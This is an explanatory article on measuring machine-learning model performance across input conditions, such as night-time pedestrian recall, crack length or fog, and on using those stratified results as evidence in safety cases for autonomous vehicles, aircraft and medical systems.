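# Measuring model performance across input conditions, and using the results in safety cases

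## Input conditions, performance plots and safety cases

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Engineers usually evaluate one by running it on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers, and reporting how often it was right. To measure performance across input conditions, they group the test cases by some property of the input, such as how dark the scene was or how far away the object was, and compute the score for each group. This matters most where a wrong output can injure someone. There the developer often has to write a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough to deploy, and a good average score is weak support for that argument if the failures are concentrated under one condition.

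### Conditions, strata and scores

An input parameter, also called a condition, is a measurable property of the input or its setting, such as distance, haze, patient age or text length. A stratum is the subset of test cases that share a value or range of one or more input parameters. For example, "pedestrians at night" is a stratum, and so is "pedestrians at night, more than 40 metres away". "Slice" is a common term for a stratum in machine-learning papers.

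The usual score for a detector is recall, the share of real objects or cases that it finds, and the miss rate is the share it misses. A detector that finds 80 of 100 real cracks has a recall of 80% and a miss rate of 20%. Neither figure counts false alarms, so a detector that raised an alarm on every image would have perfect recall. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, trained a neural network to find fatigue cracks in inspection photographs, then set its alarm threshold very low. This produced false alarms in 20% of images and reduced the miss rate to 10%. That trade is sensible for a bridge, where a person can check each alarm and a missed crack stays in the steel. False alarms would be a more serious problem in a car that brakes by itself, because each one could make the car brake unnecessarily.

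### How an average hides a weak stratum

Suppose 95% of the pedestrians a detector encounters appear by day, when its recall is 99%, and 5% appear at night, when its recall is 60%. Its overall recall is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9705, or 97.05%. You can't tell from this figure that the detector misses two of every five pedestrians at night. Night accounts for 5% of the pedestrians but about two thirds of the misses. If the detector missed every pedestrian at night, its overall recall would still be 94.05%.

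The general rule is

aggregate performance = sum over all strata of (stratum share × stratum score),

where the strata do not overlap and together cover the whole test set. For recall, the share is the stratum's share of the real objects, not of the images. The rule holds for any score that is an average over cases. Some popular scores are not averages of that kind, and for those the stratum results do not add up to the total.

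Training partly causes weak strata of this sort. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that learning algorithms traditionally minimise the average error over the training data, so they tend to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. In the example, cutting the daytime miss rate from 1% to zero would lower the overall miss rate by 0.95 percentage points, nearly twice as much as cutting the night-time miss rate by ten points.

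The aggregate also depends on the mix of cases, which can change while the model stays the same. The operational profile is how often each condition occurs in actual use. The same detector's overall recall drops to 79.5% in a fleet that meets half its pedestrians at night. The National Academies mention a medical example in which developers train an imaging system on a university hospital's patients, and a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans, then uses it.

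Kompanets and colleagues simulated inspections of several imaginary populations of bridge cracks, applying the same detection performance to each. Where the average crack was 37 mm long and lengths varied little, the network missed about 23% of the total crack length. Where the average was 372 mm, it missed about 4%. Whether the network did better than human inspectors also depended on the crack population. Compared with human performance estimated from a 2019 study of visual bridge inspection, the network missed roughly half as much among the short cracks but over ten times as much among the long ones. The human figure for long cracks is uncertain because it is extrapolated from a study that included no cracks longer than about 137 mm.

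### How to read the plots

A stratified plot is a graph or table that gives performance separately for each stratum, or as a curve over an input parameter. For a continuous parameter the natural form is the curve, with the parameter along the bottom and recall up the side. Engineers who inspect structures call this a probability-of-detection curve. Kompanets and colleagues fitted theirs to 239 photographs in which an inspector's chalk or pen marks gave the crack's true length. Each photograph counts as a hit or a miss, and the model for the probability *p* of detecting a crack of length *a* millimetres is

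log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −1.890 + 0.858 log(*a*).

This is logistic regression, a standard way to turn yes-or-no outcomes into a smooth probability. The curve gives the recall for a given crack length, about 52% at 10 mm and 81% at 50 mm. It also gives the shortest crack that meets a required recall, about 117 mm for 90%. A shaded band around the curve marks the 95% confidence limits, the range of curves consistent with the sample. A cautious reader who needs 90% recall uses the length at which the lower edge of the band, rather than the curve itself, reaches 90%.

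The shape carries information too. Rummel and Rathke, in *Flaw Detection Reliability Assessment and Analysis*, took a smooth, steep rise as the mark of an inspection under control, and a ragged curve as a sign that something other than flaw size was affecting the result. With the bridge photographs, one such factor was resolution, the number of pixels that cover each millimetre of steel. Adding it to the model as a second parameter, *r*, improved the fit by far more than chance would explain:

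log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.446 + 0.881 log(*a*) + 1.058 log(*r*).

With two parameters, the plot becomes a heat map, a grid with one parameter along each side and the score in each cell, usually shown as a colour. The table below is a small heat map with numbers instead of colours, calculated from the two equations. Its last column gives the values of the earlier curve, which ignores resolution.

| Crack length | 0.5 pixels/mm | 1.5 pixels/mm | 3 pixels/mm | 17 pixels/mm | Resolution ignored |
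|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 18% | 41% | 59% | 90% | 66% |
| 50 mm | 32% | 61% | 76% | 95% | 81% |
| 100 mm | 47% | 74% | 85% | 97% | 89% |
| 200 mm | 62% | 84% | 92% | 99% | 93% |

A heat map shows where the model performs worst, here on short cracks in coarse images (top left), and the next question is whether the system will meet those conditions in use. A curve over one parameter averages over all the others. In the last column, for example, the 81% for a 50 mm crack is an average over values from 32% to 95%. A fitted surface also gives a number for every cell, including combinations that nobody photographed, whereas a heat map of raw counts would at least leave those cells blank.

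Resolution is a practical parameter because the inspection team controls it. It equals one divided by the product of the camera's distance and the angle each pixel covers. With a camera whose pixels each cover 0.000125 radians, the team can get 3 pixels per millimetre by photographing from about 2.7 metres.

Categories such as hospital, camera model or patient group have no order, so the plot shows a bar or a point for each category instead of a curve, with a line through it for the confidence interval. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a software toolbox for such analyses, give an example in which the result depends on the metric plotted. They trained a model on chest X-rays and looked at the label "no finding", which amounts to calling the patient healthy. Among patients who did have a disease, the share whom the model wrongly called healthy differed significantly between racial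 groups. But a second plot, of how well the model ranked healthy patients above sick ones regardless of the threshold, showed no significant difference.

Both plots are correct. The single threshold produced a different trade-off between the two kinds of error in each group, so it is at least part of the problem. With roughly 350 patients per group, the test could also have missed a modest difference in ranking. In a second example, on skin lesions, accuracy varied between groups mainly because the share of malignant lesions varied, so the differences in accuracy are weak evidence about the model. It helps to check what affects the score before comparing the bars.

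### What binning can hide

An engineer can also turn a continuous parameter into categories by dividing it into ranges, or bins. Bins are easy to explain and make no assumption about the shape of the curve, but they hide any variation within a bin. For example, if pedestrians are evenly spread over distance, a detector that finds everyone up to 45 metres away and no one from 45 to 50 metres would produce a bar showing 90% recall for pedestrians "under 50 metres".

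In the bridge study, Kompanets and colleagues fitted the smooth surface and also sorted their images into four resolution bins, the last of which ran from 4 to 30 pixels per millimetre. According to the surface, recall for a 20 mm crack rises from about 66% at one end of that bin to 94% at the other, but binning gives only one value for the whole range. They also had too few photographs to fill the bins, so they made shrunken copies until each bin held at least 60. They warn that the choice of bin boundaries is arbitrary and can strongly affect the confidence limits, and they prefer the smooth model.

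The smooth model can also hide a weakness. A logistic curve of this kind can only rise or only fall, so it would not show a dip if a detector did badly at middle distances and well on either side. On the bridge data, the two methods predicted hits and misses about equally well, with the bins slightly better. A simple safeguard when using bins is to temporarily split grouped ranges more finely and see whether any new dangerous behaviour appears, as *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) recommends.

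### Where the practice came from

The curves are much older than the neural networks. Designers of aircraft and similar structures came to assume that every critical spot in a part already contains a flaw, and to calculate how large that flaw could be without growing to a dangerous size in service. According to NTIAC's *A Technology Assessment of Probability of Detection (POD) for Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (2001), the part is then safe only if inspection catches every flaw above the assumed size. An average detection rate over flaws of all sizes doesn't show whether it does. In Rummel and Rathke's phrase, attention has to move "from the smallest flaw detected to the largest flaw missed".

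Rummel and colleagues introduced the probability-of-detection curve in 1971, and it became the standard way to present inspection results. Originally, inspectors examined specimens with many known flaws, and analysts sorted the flaws by size into lots of 60 and plotted each lot's detection rate at the size of its largest flaw. This was conservative, because the smaller flaws in a lot were harder to find and lowered the rate plotted for the largest. NASA traces its list of detectable flaw sizes to the Space Shuttle programme of the early 1970s. The aircraft industry adopted the target that inspection should find a crack of the critical size with 90% probability, at 95% confidence. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) still describes this target as best practice.

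Subgroup reporting in medicine and face analysis grew out of a different worry, that a product might work well for some people and badly for others. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In medical machine learning, Sutariya and Petersen describe analysis by patient group and recording conditions as "becoming the accepted norm". These breakdowns also reveal faults unrelated to fairness, such as a model failing on one make of scanner.

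### Operating limits and safety cases

No test can cover every situation, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody could even list every conceivable driving situation. Developers therefore specify an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which they designed the system to work. The term comes from automated driving, where BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives as examples restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the term to any AI-based system. In practice an ODD is largely a list of input parameters with permitted ranges, plus the relations between them. Relations that depend on something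 like weather are harder to write down than the ranges.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the idea to general-purpose models, on the grounds that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties but not where people will use it.

The ODD defines the conditions in which the system is allowed to operate, and the operational profile gives how often it encounters each condition. If a detector finds only 60% of pedestrians at night, its developer can improve the detector or exclude night from the ODD. Excluding night works only if the system can reliably detect darkness, and the National Academies caution that the component that does this may also rely on machine learning and make mistakes.

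A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in their templates for autonomous systems, build safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system or one of its parts. Evidence is factual material, such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. "The system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to support directly, so the writer breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can directly support each one. One such claim is "The detector finds enough pedestrians at night", for which a stratified plot is relevant evidence.

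Regulators have begun to ask for safety cases. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which are based on a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft rules set no single bright-line measure of performance.

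## How a stratified result supports a claim in a safety case

A stratified plot directly supports only a narrow claim, such as "the detector finds enough stop signs in fog". The top claim of a safety case, that the system is safe enough to use, is much broader. Several steps of reasoning connect the two, and most need evidence that isn't in the plot.

### From a fog plot to the top claim

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. They plot the detector's mean average precision against the amount of fog. This score, from 0 to 1, combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are right and how closely its boxes fit the signs. The required score is 0.90, and the curve drops below that once the fog level passes 0.5. These numbers illustrate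 the method and are not measurements.

The argument runs upward from the plot:

1. The score stays at 0.90 or better for fog levels up to 0.5.
2. The car will not normally meet thicker fog, so the detector meets the requirement in fog.
3. The detector also meets it in rain, in glare, in bright and dark surroundings, and when a sign is partly hidden or damaged.
4. A score of 0.90 means that the detector finds a stop sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it, reports a non-existent sign in less than 1% of frames, and places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
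5. A detector that does all this lets the car stop where it should, so its contribution to the risk is acceptable.

The plot is evidence for step 1 only. Step 2 depends on weather records for the places where the car will drive, and on converting the fog scale into a measure such as visibility in metres. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) similarly warn in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that a user can learn little about how a network will cope with rain from a mathematical proof that it tolerates tiny changes in pixel values.

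Step 3 is difficult because conditions occur together. The levels listed in the example allow 1,728 combinations, and the developers are supposed to collect images of every viable one. The fog curve, like any curve over one parameter, averages over the others. These include distance, which isn't on the list of conditions even though step 4 depends on it. A detector could maintain its score in moderate fog by finding all the near signs while missing most of those at 70 metres.

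The weakness of step 4 is that different mixtures of errors can produce the same score. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the developer to justify the 0.90 by showing that a detector with that score meets all three requirements. Plotting recall, false reports and position error separately would be simpler. Step 5 depends on an analysis of the whole vehicle, including its brakes and how many missed signs would be tolerable.

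### Where conditions enter AMLAS

The example comes from AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that researchers at the University of York devised for building a component's safety case alongside the component. Each of its six stages has a template argument for the developer to fill in.

In the first stage, engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements apply to the component. In the second, they turn these into requirements on the model and list the conditions under which it must meet them, with a range for each. In the third, developers label each image with its conditions and count the images for each condition. In the stop-sign example, they find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. In the fourth, they train candidate models and test them on data held back from training. Hawkins and colleagues describe a case in which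 a model fails more often on images with bright sunlight than on the rest, so the developers collect more of them.

The fog plot belongs in the fifth stage, verification. The testers use data that the developers have never seen, and they deliberately include many hard cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. The overall average therefore does not estimate performance on the road, but the results by condition are still usable, and an analyst can reweight them by the operational profile. In the sixth stage, deployment, engineers repeat tests on the car's own hardware and set up monitors that detect when conditions in use differ from those assumed.

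*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues), a forerunner of AMLAS, placed the claim about the model beside separate claims about integration, monitoring and later updates. A plot made before deployment can't establish any of those other claims. Paterson and colleagues mention a prostate-cancer program that correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The original analysis had missed this hazard, which was revealed when clinics used the program. Each of those cases would count as a success in a plot of recall.

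Engineers have also applied AMLAS to a wildfire alarm, the SMIRK emergency braking system and a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. These applications show that people can use the method, but Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it works.

### What a test score has to imply

In 2019 Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, set out the reasoning behind such arguments more formally. They specify a component by a contract, which consists of assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. An assumption might be that objects hide at most half of a pedestrian, and the guarantee that the detector finds the pedestrian and places the box within a few pixels. No learned model keeps its guarantee for every input, so the contract requires it to hold with at least a stated probability. In simplified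 form, the argument is

if *E*(*s*) > measurement target, then P(guarantee holds, given that the assumptions hold) > required performance,

where *E*(*s*) is the score on a test sample *s*. An engineer can measure the left side. The right side concerns every input that the component might meet within its assumptions, and no feasible amount of testing covers them all. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, calls the inference from one to the other a "leap of faith", which developers should make as small as possible.

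Burton also defines the probability on the right by weighting each input by how often it occurs in the ODD. If the inputs are grouped into strata, this becomes the rule for aggregate performance, with each stratum weighted by its share of the operational profile. However, nobody can fully know those frequencies for something as complex as driving. *CUBICS* (2026) develops the contract idea by giving each situation its own assumptions and guarantees, so a camera system can have weaker guarantees in heavy rain than in clear weather. The guarantees of one component then serve as evidence for the assumptions of the next.

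Burton and colleagues identify four claims that the developer has to support before the inference is reasonable, one of which is that the tests can reveal faults. A stratified plot helps support this claim because good daytime results can't hide a fault that occurs only in night images. The plot doesn't help reveal a fault linked to a property that nobody plotted.

Burton and colleagues trained a small neural network on CityPersons, a collection of street photographs, and examined its feature maps, which are internal grids of numbers that record where in an image a learned pattern occurs. They picked ten maps that respond mainly to the lower half of the body. On 383 test images, these maps were active in 80% to 85% of cases, but in only 5% to 25% after the researchers masked the lower half of each detected pedestrian. The network had learned to detect lower bodies, which a count of missed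 pedestrians would not have shown. However, the researchers chose the maps for this response, so a drop was to be expected, and they did not report how many masked pedestrians the network missed. The result is a good reason to split the stratum "half hidden" into "legs hidden" and "upper body hidden" and test both, but it does not show that the detector is dangerous.

The sample also has to represent the inputs the component will receive in use. Printing the number of cases beside each point on a plot shows which conditions the sample barely covers, and reweighting can correct for a shortage of night images. Neither helps if the night images in the sample differ from those the component will receive. In the stop-sign example, the photographs come from Germany, but the car will drive in Britain. Burton and colleagues add that test data are likely to share the biases of the training data, so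 both may lack the same rare cases.

Another claim is that the score reflects the performance that matters. Plotting by distance helps, since a missed car may be harmless at 100 metres but not at 15. But the timing of misses matters too. Suppose one detector misses each pedestrian in one frame out of 20, and another never detects one pedestrian in 20. Both have a recall of 95%, and if the pedestrians the second detector misses are spread evenly over the strata, the two plots are identical. The first detector is much safer, because software that tracks objects from frame to frame can bridge a one-frame gap.

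Finally, the results have to extend to inputs that nobody tested. A smooth curve gives some support for values between the tested points, but it can hide isolated failures. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that predicts stopping distance and behaves safely across an evenly spaced grid of weather values, except at three isolated points. A coarser grid could have missed all three. Formal proof doesn't remove this problem. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes an approach in which engineers can prove a vehicle safe as long as its perception errors stay within set bounds, but they rely on recorded data to check that the errors do so.

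### From missed frames to crashes

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how a detector's misses could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. Their vehicle drives at up to 40 km/h, and its detector processes ten laser scans, or frames, per second. The tracking software drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and in the worst case five further frames without braking cause a collision. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses during an approach of at most 55 frames. They expected more misses in crowded scenes, so they split the test frames into two strata.

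| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper 99% confidence limit | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses at that limit | 1.15 in 100,000 | 206 in 100,000 |
| Largest plausible share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 1.1 in 100,000 | 8.9 in 100,000 |

The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but they account for 89% of the calculated risk. This is because the test included only 67 crowded frames, which leaves the miss rate there very uncertain, and the chance of 14 misses rises steeply with the miss rate. The remedy is to test on more crowded frames. If 1,479 of them gave the same 4.5% miss rate, the total calculated risk would fall by almost nine tenths with no change to the detector.

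Salay and colleagues then multiplied the total by how often the vehicle approaches a stopped car, which they assumed to be once every 500 metres. The result is an upper limit of 2.2 crashes per ten million frames, or about one per 5,000 km at 40 km/h. That rate would be terrible for a car, but the calculation pessimistically assumes a stopped car at every junction and a crash whenever there are 14 misses.

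One assumption, that misses in successive frames are independent, errs in the other direction. As Salay and colleagues acknowledge, a detector that misses an unusual car once is likely to keep missing it. If the detector failed in every frame for one stopped car in a hundred, the chance of a dangerous run of misses would be at least 1%, a hundred times the calculated limit.

The shares must also account for conditions that tend to occur together. ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle's functions perform inadequately without a fault. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard requires developers to allow for dependence between driving situations and the conditions that cause failures. For example, heavy rain is more common when the road is slippery, so multiplying the two separate frequencies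 would understate how often they coincide.

### What to do about a weak stratum

A developer who finds a weak stratum has several options, and each changes the argument differently.

| Response | Change to the argument | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Collect training data for the stratum and retrain | The claims stay the same | New results for every stratum, since retraining can make others worse |
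| Narrow the ODD | The assumptions now exclude the condition | The system recognises the condition and stays out of it |
| Add a sensor or a check on the outputs | The requirement applies to the combination | The share of the model's errors that the addition catches |
| Slow down or behave more cautiously | The model may need to meet a lower requirement | The vehicle is safe at the lower level of performance |
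| Hand over to a human | A person becomes part of the system | The person is available, alert and given enough time |

Retraining the model requires the least revision to the safety argument. In Salay and colleagues' scheme, the developer replaces the performance figures at the bottom of the argument and recalculates everything above them. However, developers who have studied the failures in a test set can tune the model to those cases, so the set no longer provides independent evidence.

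If a model performs poorly in some conditions, the ODD can be narrowed to exclude them, but the safety case then needs evidence that the system will stay inside the new limits. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector intended only for daylight, in a car that measures the light level and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. Here, the evidence must show that the light sensor is reliable, that the car reacts in time, and that the driver is ready to take over. Fog may leave only seconds for this handover, much less time than dusk does. In a car with no driver, the automated system is responsible by default for staying inside the ODD, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out.

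The value of an added sensor depends on how well it performs on the cases that the first one misses. Suppose a camera misses 40% of pedestrians at night and a radar finds 90% of all pedestrians. If the radar does equally well on the pedestrians that the camera missed, the pair misses 4%. But if the camera also missed every pedestrian that the radar misses, perhaps because both sensors detect children poorly, the pair misses 10%. Burton calls the share of errors caught in this way diagnostic coverage, and sets a target for each class of error. Missed objects may be harder to catch afterwards than false alarms, so the model itself may have to meet a stricter requirement on misses.

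### The objection that nobody can list every condition

Developers can only plot conditions that they have thought of. In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the system and so leads to hazardous behaviour. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes the number of such conditions in the real world as infinite. Developers can also choose the wrong conditions. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) gives a hypothetical case in which engineers add traffic density to their model of missed detections. The result satisfies both the experts and the benchmark, but an unrecorded third variable is the real cause of the missed detections.

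ISO 21448 divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless, so it does not depend on a complete list of them. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that developers first deal with the known hazards, then search for unknown ones, and finally judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is a reasonable way to organise the work, but the final judgement is still hard to make. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, and instead suggests 16 methods of evaluating the remaining risk.

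Salay and colleagues make the gap explicit by adding a term to their sum for crashes outside their listed hazards. They suggest basing it on a US classification of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported crashes, which would leave 0.6% for this term. That figure comes from human drivers, who make different mistakes from automated systems, and it concerns driving situations, not conditions that impair perception. If a condition that impairs perception is not listed, it goes into the "uncrowded" column of their table, which they treat as normal driving.

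Software can also look for conditions in the data. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) proposes grouping similar inputs automatically, using a typical image to represent each group, and estimating how reliable the detector is in each. This can find weak strata that no engineer thought of, but only if the data contains examples of them.

Another reply is to estimate how much is missing. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, adapt the Good–Turing formula, which statisticians use to estimate how many animals in a habitat belong to species that a survey has not yet recorded. The estimated share of future cases that will fall into combinations not yet seen is

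number of combinations seen exactly once / number of cases in the sample.

If 1,000 randomly collected images include 50 combinations of conditions that appear only once, about 5% of future images will show a combination absent from the sample. Pal and colleagues extend this estimate to combinations with too few examples. They report that about 95% of use falls into states with fewer than five examples, for both wearable motion sensors and hospital admissions.

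The 95% figure reflects how the data were divided more than it reflects either application. The hospital sample had only 275 admissions, sorted by detailed diagnosis codes, so few codes could have appeared five times. The results were also calculated from the observed frequencies, which give unseen states a probability of zero, rather than from the Good–Turing formula. The formula is useful for finding out how thinly a test set covers combinations of listed conditions, but it can't detect a condition that nobody recorded.

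The overall failure rate on a random sample of real operation includes failures under unlisted conditions, which is a good reason to report it beside the stratified plot. This only works for conditions that are fairly common. A condition that affects one image in 100,000 will probably be absent from a random sample of 10,000, and then neither the overall rate nor the plot will show the problem, even if the detector always fails under that condition.

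## How the required performance is set for each condition

A stratified plot shows how well a model performs in each condition, but not whether that is good enough. Judging that requires an acceptance threshold, the level of performance needed to meet a safety requirement, which is drawn as a line on the plot. In the stop-sign example, the line was at 0.90 for every level of fog, but the threshold need not be the same for near and distant pedestrians, or for clear and foggy mornings. Developers derive thresholds from the physics of the vehicle, a safety target for the whole system, what people can see, or regulations. The same model can pass under one of these methods and fail under another.

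### Stopping distance

An emergency brake can prevent a collision only if the detector finds the pedestrian while the car still has room to stop. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, calculate that distance as

*d* = 2 m + 4 m + *v*² / (2*μg*) + *vt*,

where *v* is the car's speed, *μ* the friction coefficient between tyres and road, *g* the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and *t* the processing time. The term *v*²/(2*μg*) is the distance the car covers while braking, and *vt* is the distance it covers before the brakes engage. The 4 metres run from the rear axle to the front of the car, and the 2 metres are an added margin. Feifel and colleagues round each of the last two terms up to a whole metre.

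If the friction coefficient is 0.3 and the processing time is 0.4 seconds, the formula gives 2 + 4 + 12 + 4 = 22 metres at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) and 2 + 4 + 33 + 6 = 45 metres at 50 km/h. The distance roughly doubles when speed rises by two thirds, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

A coefficient of 0.3 describes a slippery road, and dry asphalt is nearer 0.8. The table applies the formula to both.

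| Speed | Slippery road (0.3) | Dry road (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 22 m | 15 m |
| 50 km/h | 45 m | 25 m |
| 72 km/h (45 mph) | 84 m | 41 m |

The road surface affects the threshold even though it may not affect the detector. Rain and snow increase the distance at which the car needs a detection and also make distant pedestrians harder to see. Processing time adds to this distance too. If the software waits another half second to confirm a detection, the car needs 7 more metres at 50 km/h.

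Feifel and colleagues use the 22-metre distance to sort test cases. In Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, an adult at that distance is about 190 pixels tall, so they count clearly visible pedestrians of at least that height as foreground and smaller ones as background. They reason that missing someone directly in front of the car is worse than missing someone in a distant crowd. Most researchers benchmark on a subset of pedestrians selected by visibility and height in pixels, which can leave out a person standing right in front of the car.

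The 190-pixel line fits only one speed, and for 50 km/h it would have to drop to about 90 pixels. It also assumes a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall. A child of 1.1 metres reaches 190 pixels only at about 14 metres, so a child 20 metres away would count as background despite already being inside the stopping distance. Sorting by measured distance would avoid this.

The formula shows where a miss matters, but it does not set an acceptable miss rate. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a claim that a system detects all red traffic lights from further away than the vehicle's stopping distance. No finite test can establish "all", so the claim has to include an acceptable miss rate, which must come from a source other than the formula.

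### From a safety target to a miss rate

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to turn a numerical safety target, which aviation engineers already use, into a requirement on a neural network. Its example is an aircraft emergency braking system that uses a camera to detect "no entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and alerts the crew when it detects one.

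The pilots also look for the signs, so the alert is a second layer of protection. The safety assessment rates its failure as minor, and aviation guidance allows minor failures a probability of up to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Engineers divide this allowance among the components using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. They allot 4 in 10,000 per flight to missed signs. An aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.

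The stopping distance determines how many images the detector can process in time. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s, the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at 6 m/s², so stopping takes about 66 metres. The system has to work from 85 metres away. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which the detector processes 12 images. The software confirms a sign only if the detector finds it in at least 6 of them.

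If every image has the same chance *p* of a miss, and the misses are independent, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution:

P(sign missed) = sum over *i* from 7 to 12 of C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*),

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. Working this out for several miss rates gives the following.

| Miss rate per image | Chance of missing the sign |
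|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 2 million |
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 12.4% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 260 |
| 30% | 1 in 26 |

The system may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000, so on these assumptions the detector can miss at most 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

The required performance is sensitive to modelling choices. The earlier analysis that Pai revises allowed a miss rate of 19% for the same braking system and required only five hits. The exact binomial calculation for those figures gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice Pai's target. Requiring fewer hits also makes false alerts more likely. Pai's calculation leaves out false alerts, which Pai says makes the present requirements too optimistic.

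As in Salay and colleagues' calculation for stopped cars, independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If a detector with a 10% miss rate per image found each sign either in all 12 images or in none, it would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target rate. Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is harmless when setting requirements, as long as engineers verify the requirements on realistic sequences. This is right for the requirement on a whole taxi operation, because such a detector would fail it. But the same detector would meet the requirement for single images, so meeting that requirement doesn't guarantee meeting the target.

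The steep rise in the table also means that averaging miss rates across conditions understates the chance of missing a sign. Suppose 5% of taxi operations take place in fog, where the miss rate is 30%, and the miss rate is 5% the rest of the time. The average is 6.25%, which meets the 10% limit. In fog, however, the system misses one sign in 26. Over all taxi operations it misses about 19 signs in 10,000, nearly ten times the target, and almost all of them in fog. The engineer therefore has to either apply the 10% limit within each condition, or calculate the chance of a missed sign for each condition and then average those chances.

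Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, follow a similar chain for a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane. They start from a probability of less than 1 in 100 million per hour that the car leaves its safe area. They then use the widths of the car and the lane, among other things, to conclude that the estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. That is about 1.4 seconds at the frame rate implied by their other figures.

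Unlike Pai, they try to allow for errors that persist from one frame to the next by increasing the risk by a factor of 1.05 per frame. This gives a maximum error rate of 2.7%, or a minimum accuracy of 97.3%. But they finally require an accuracy of only 88.9%, which permits four times as many errors. They explain the lower figure by other protections in the system and by test results, but give no calculation. They also require a recall above 91.0% and a precision (the share of reported lane markings that are real) above 99.5%. The decimal places suggest more certainty than the reasoning supports. Still, because they wrote out every step, a reviewer can find the weak step and ask for better evidence there.

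### What people can still see

Another approach is to expect a camera system to handle whatever people can. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured how well people recognise cars in altered photographs. They altered the photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness. About 2,000 people took part, viewing each image for a fifth of a second and deciding whether it contained a car.

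Hu and colleagues scored the visible damage to each image from 0 (none) to 1, using an existing measure of how much visual information survives. They then found the score at which people became significantly less accurate than they were on the original images. This score was 0.98 for blur, 0.91 for noise, 0.87 for brightness, 0.84 for frost and 0.77 for contrast, but only 0.48 for random changes of colour. For damage up to this score, the model's average accuracy must be no lower than on the original images.

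A second requirement is consistency, meaning that the model must not change its answers more often than it does when the alteration is minimal. Engineers can check this on unlabelled images from the road because it needs no correct labels. The limits for consistency and accuracy can differ widely. When contrast was altered, people's answers became less consistent at 0.28, long before their accuracy dropped.

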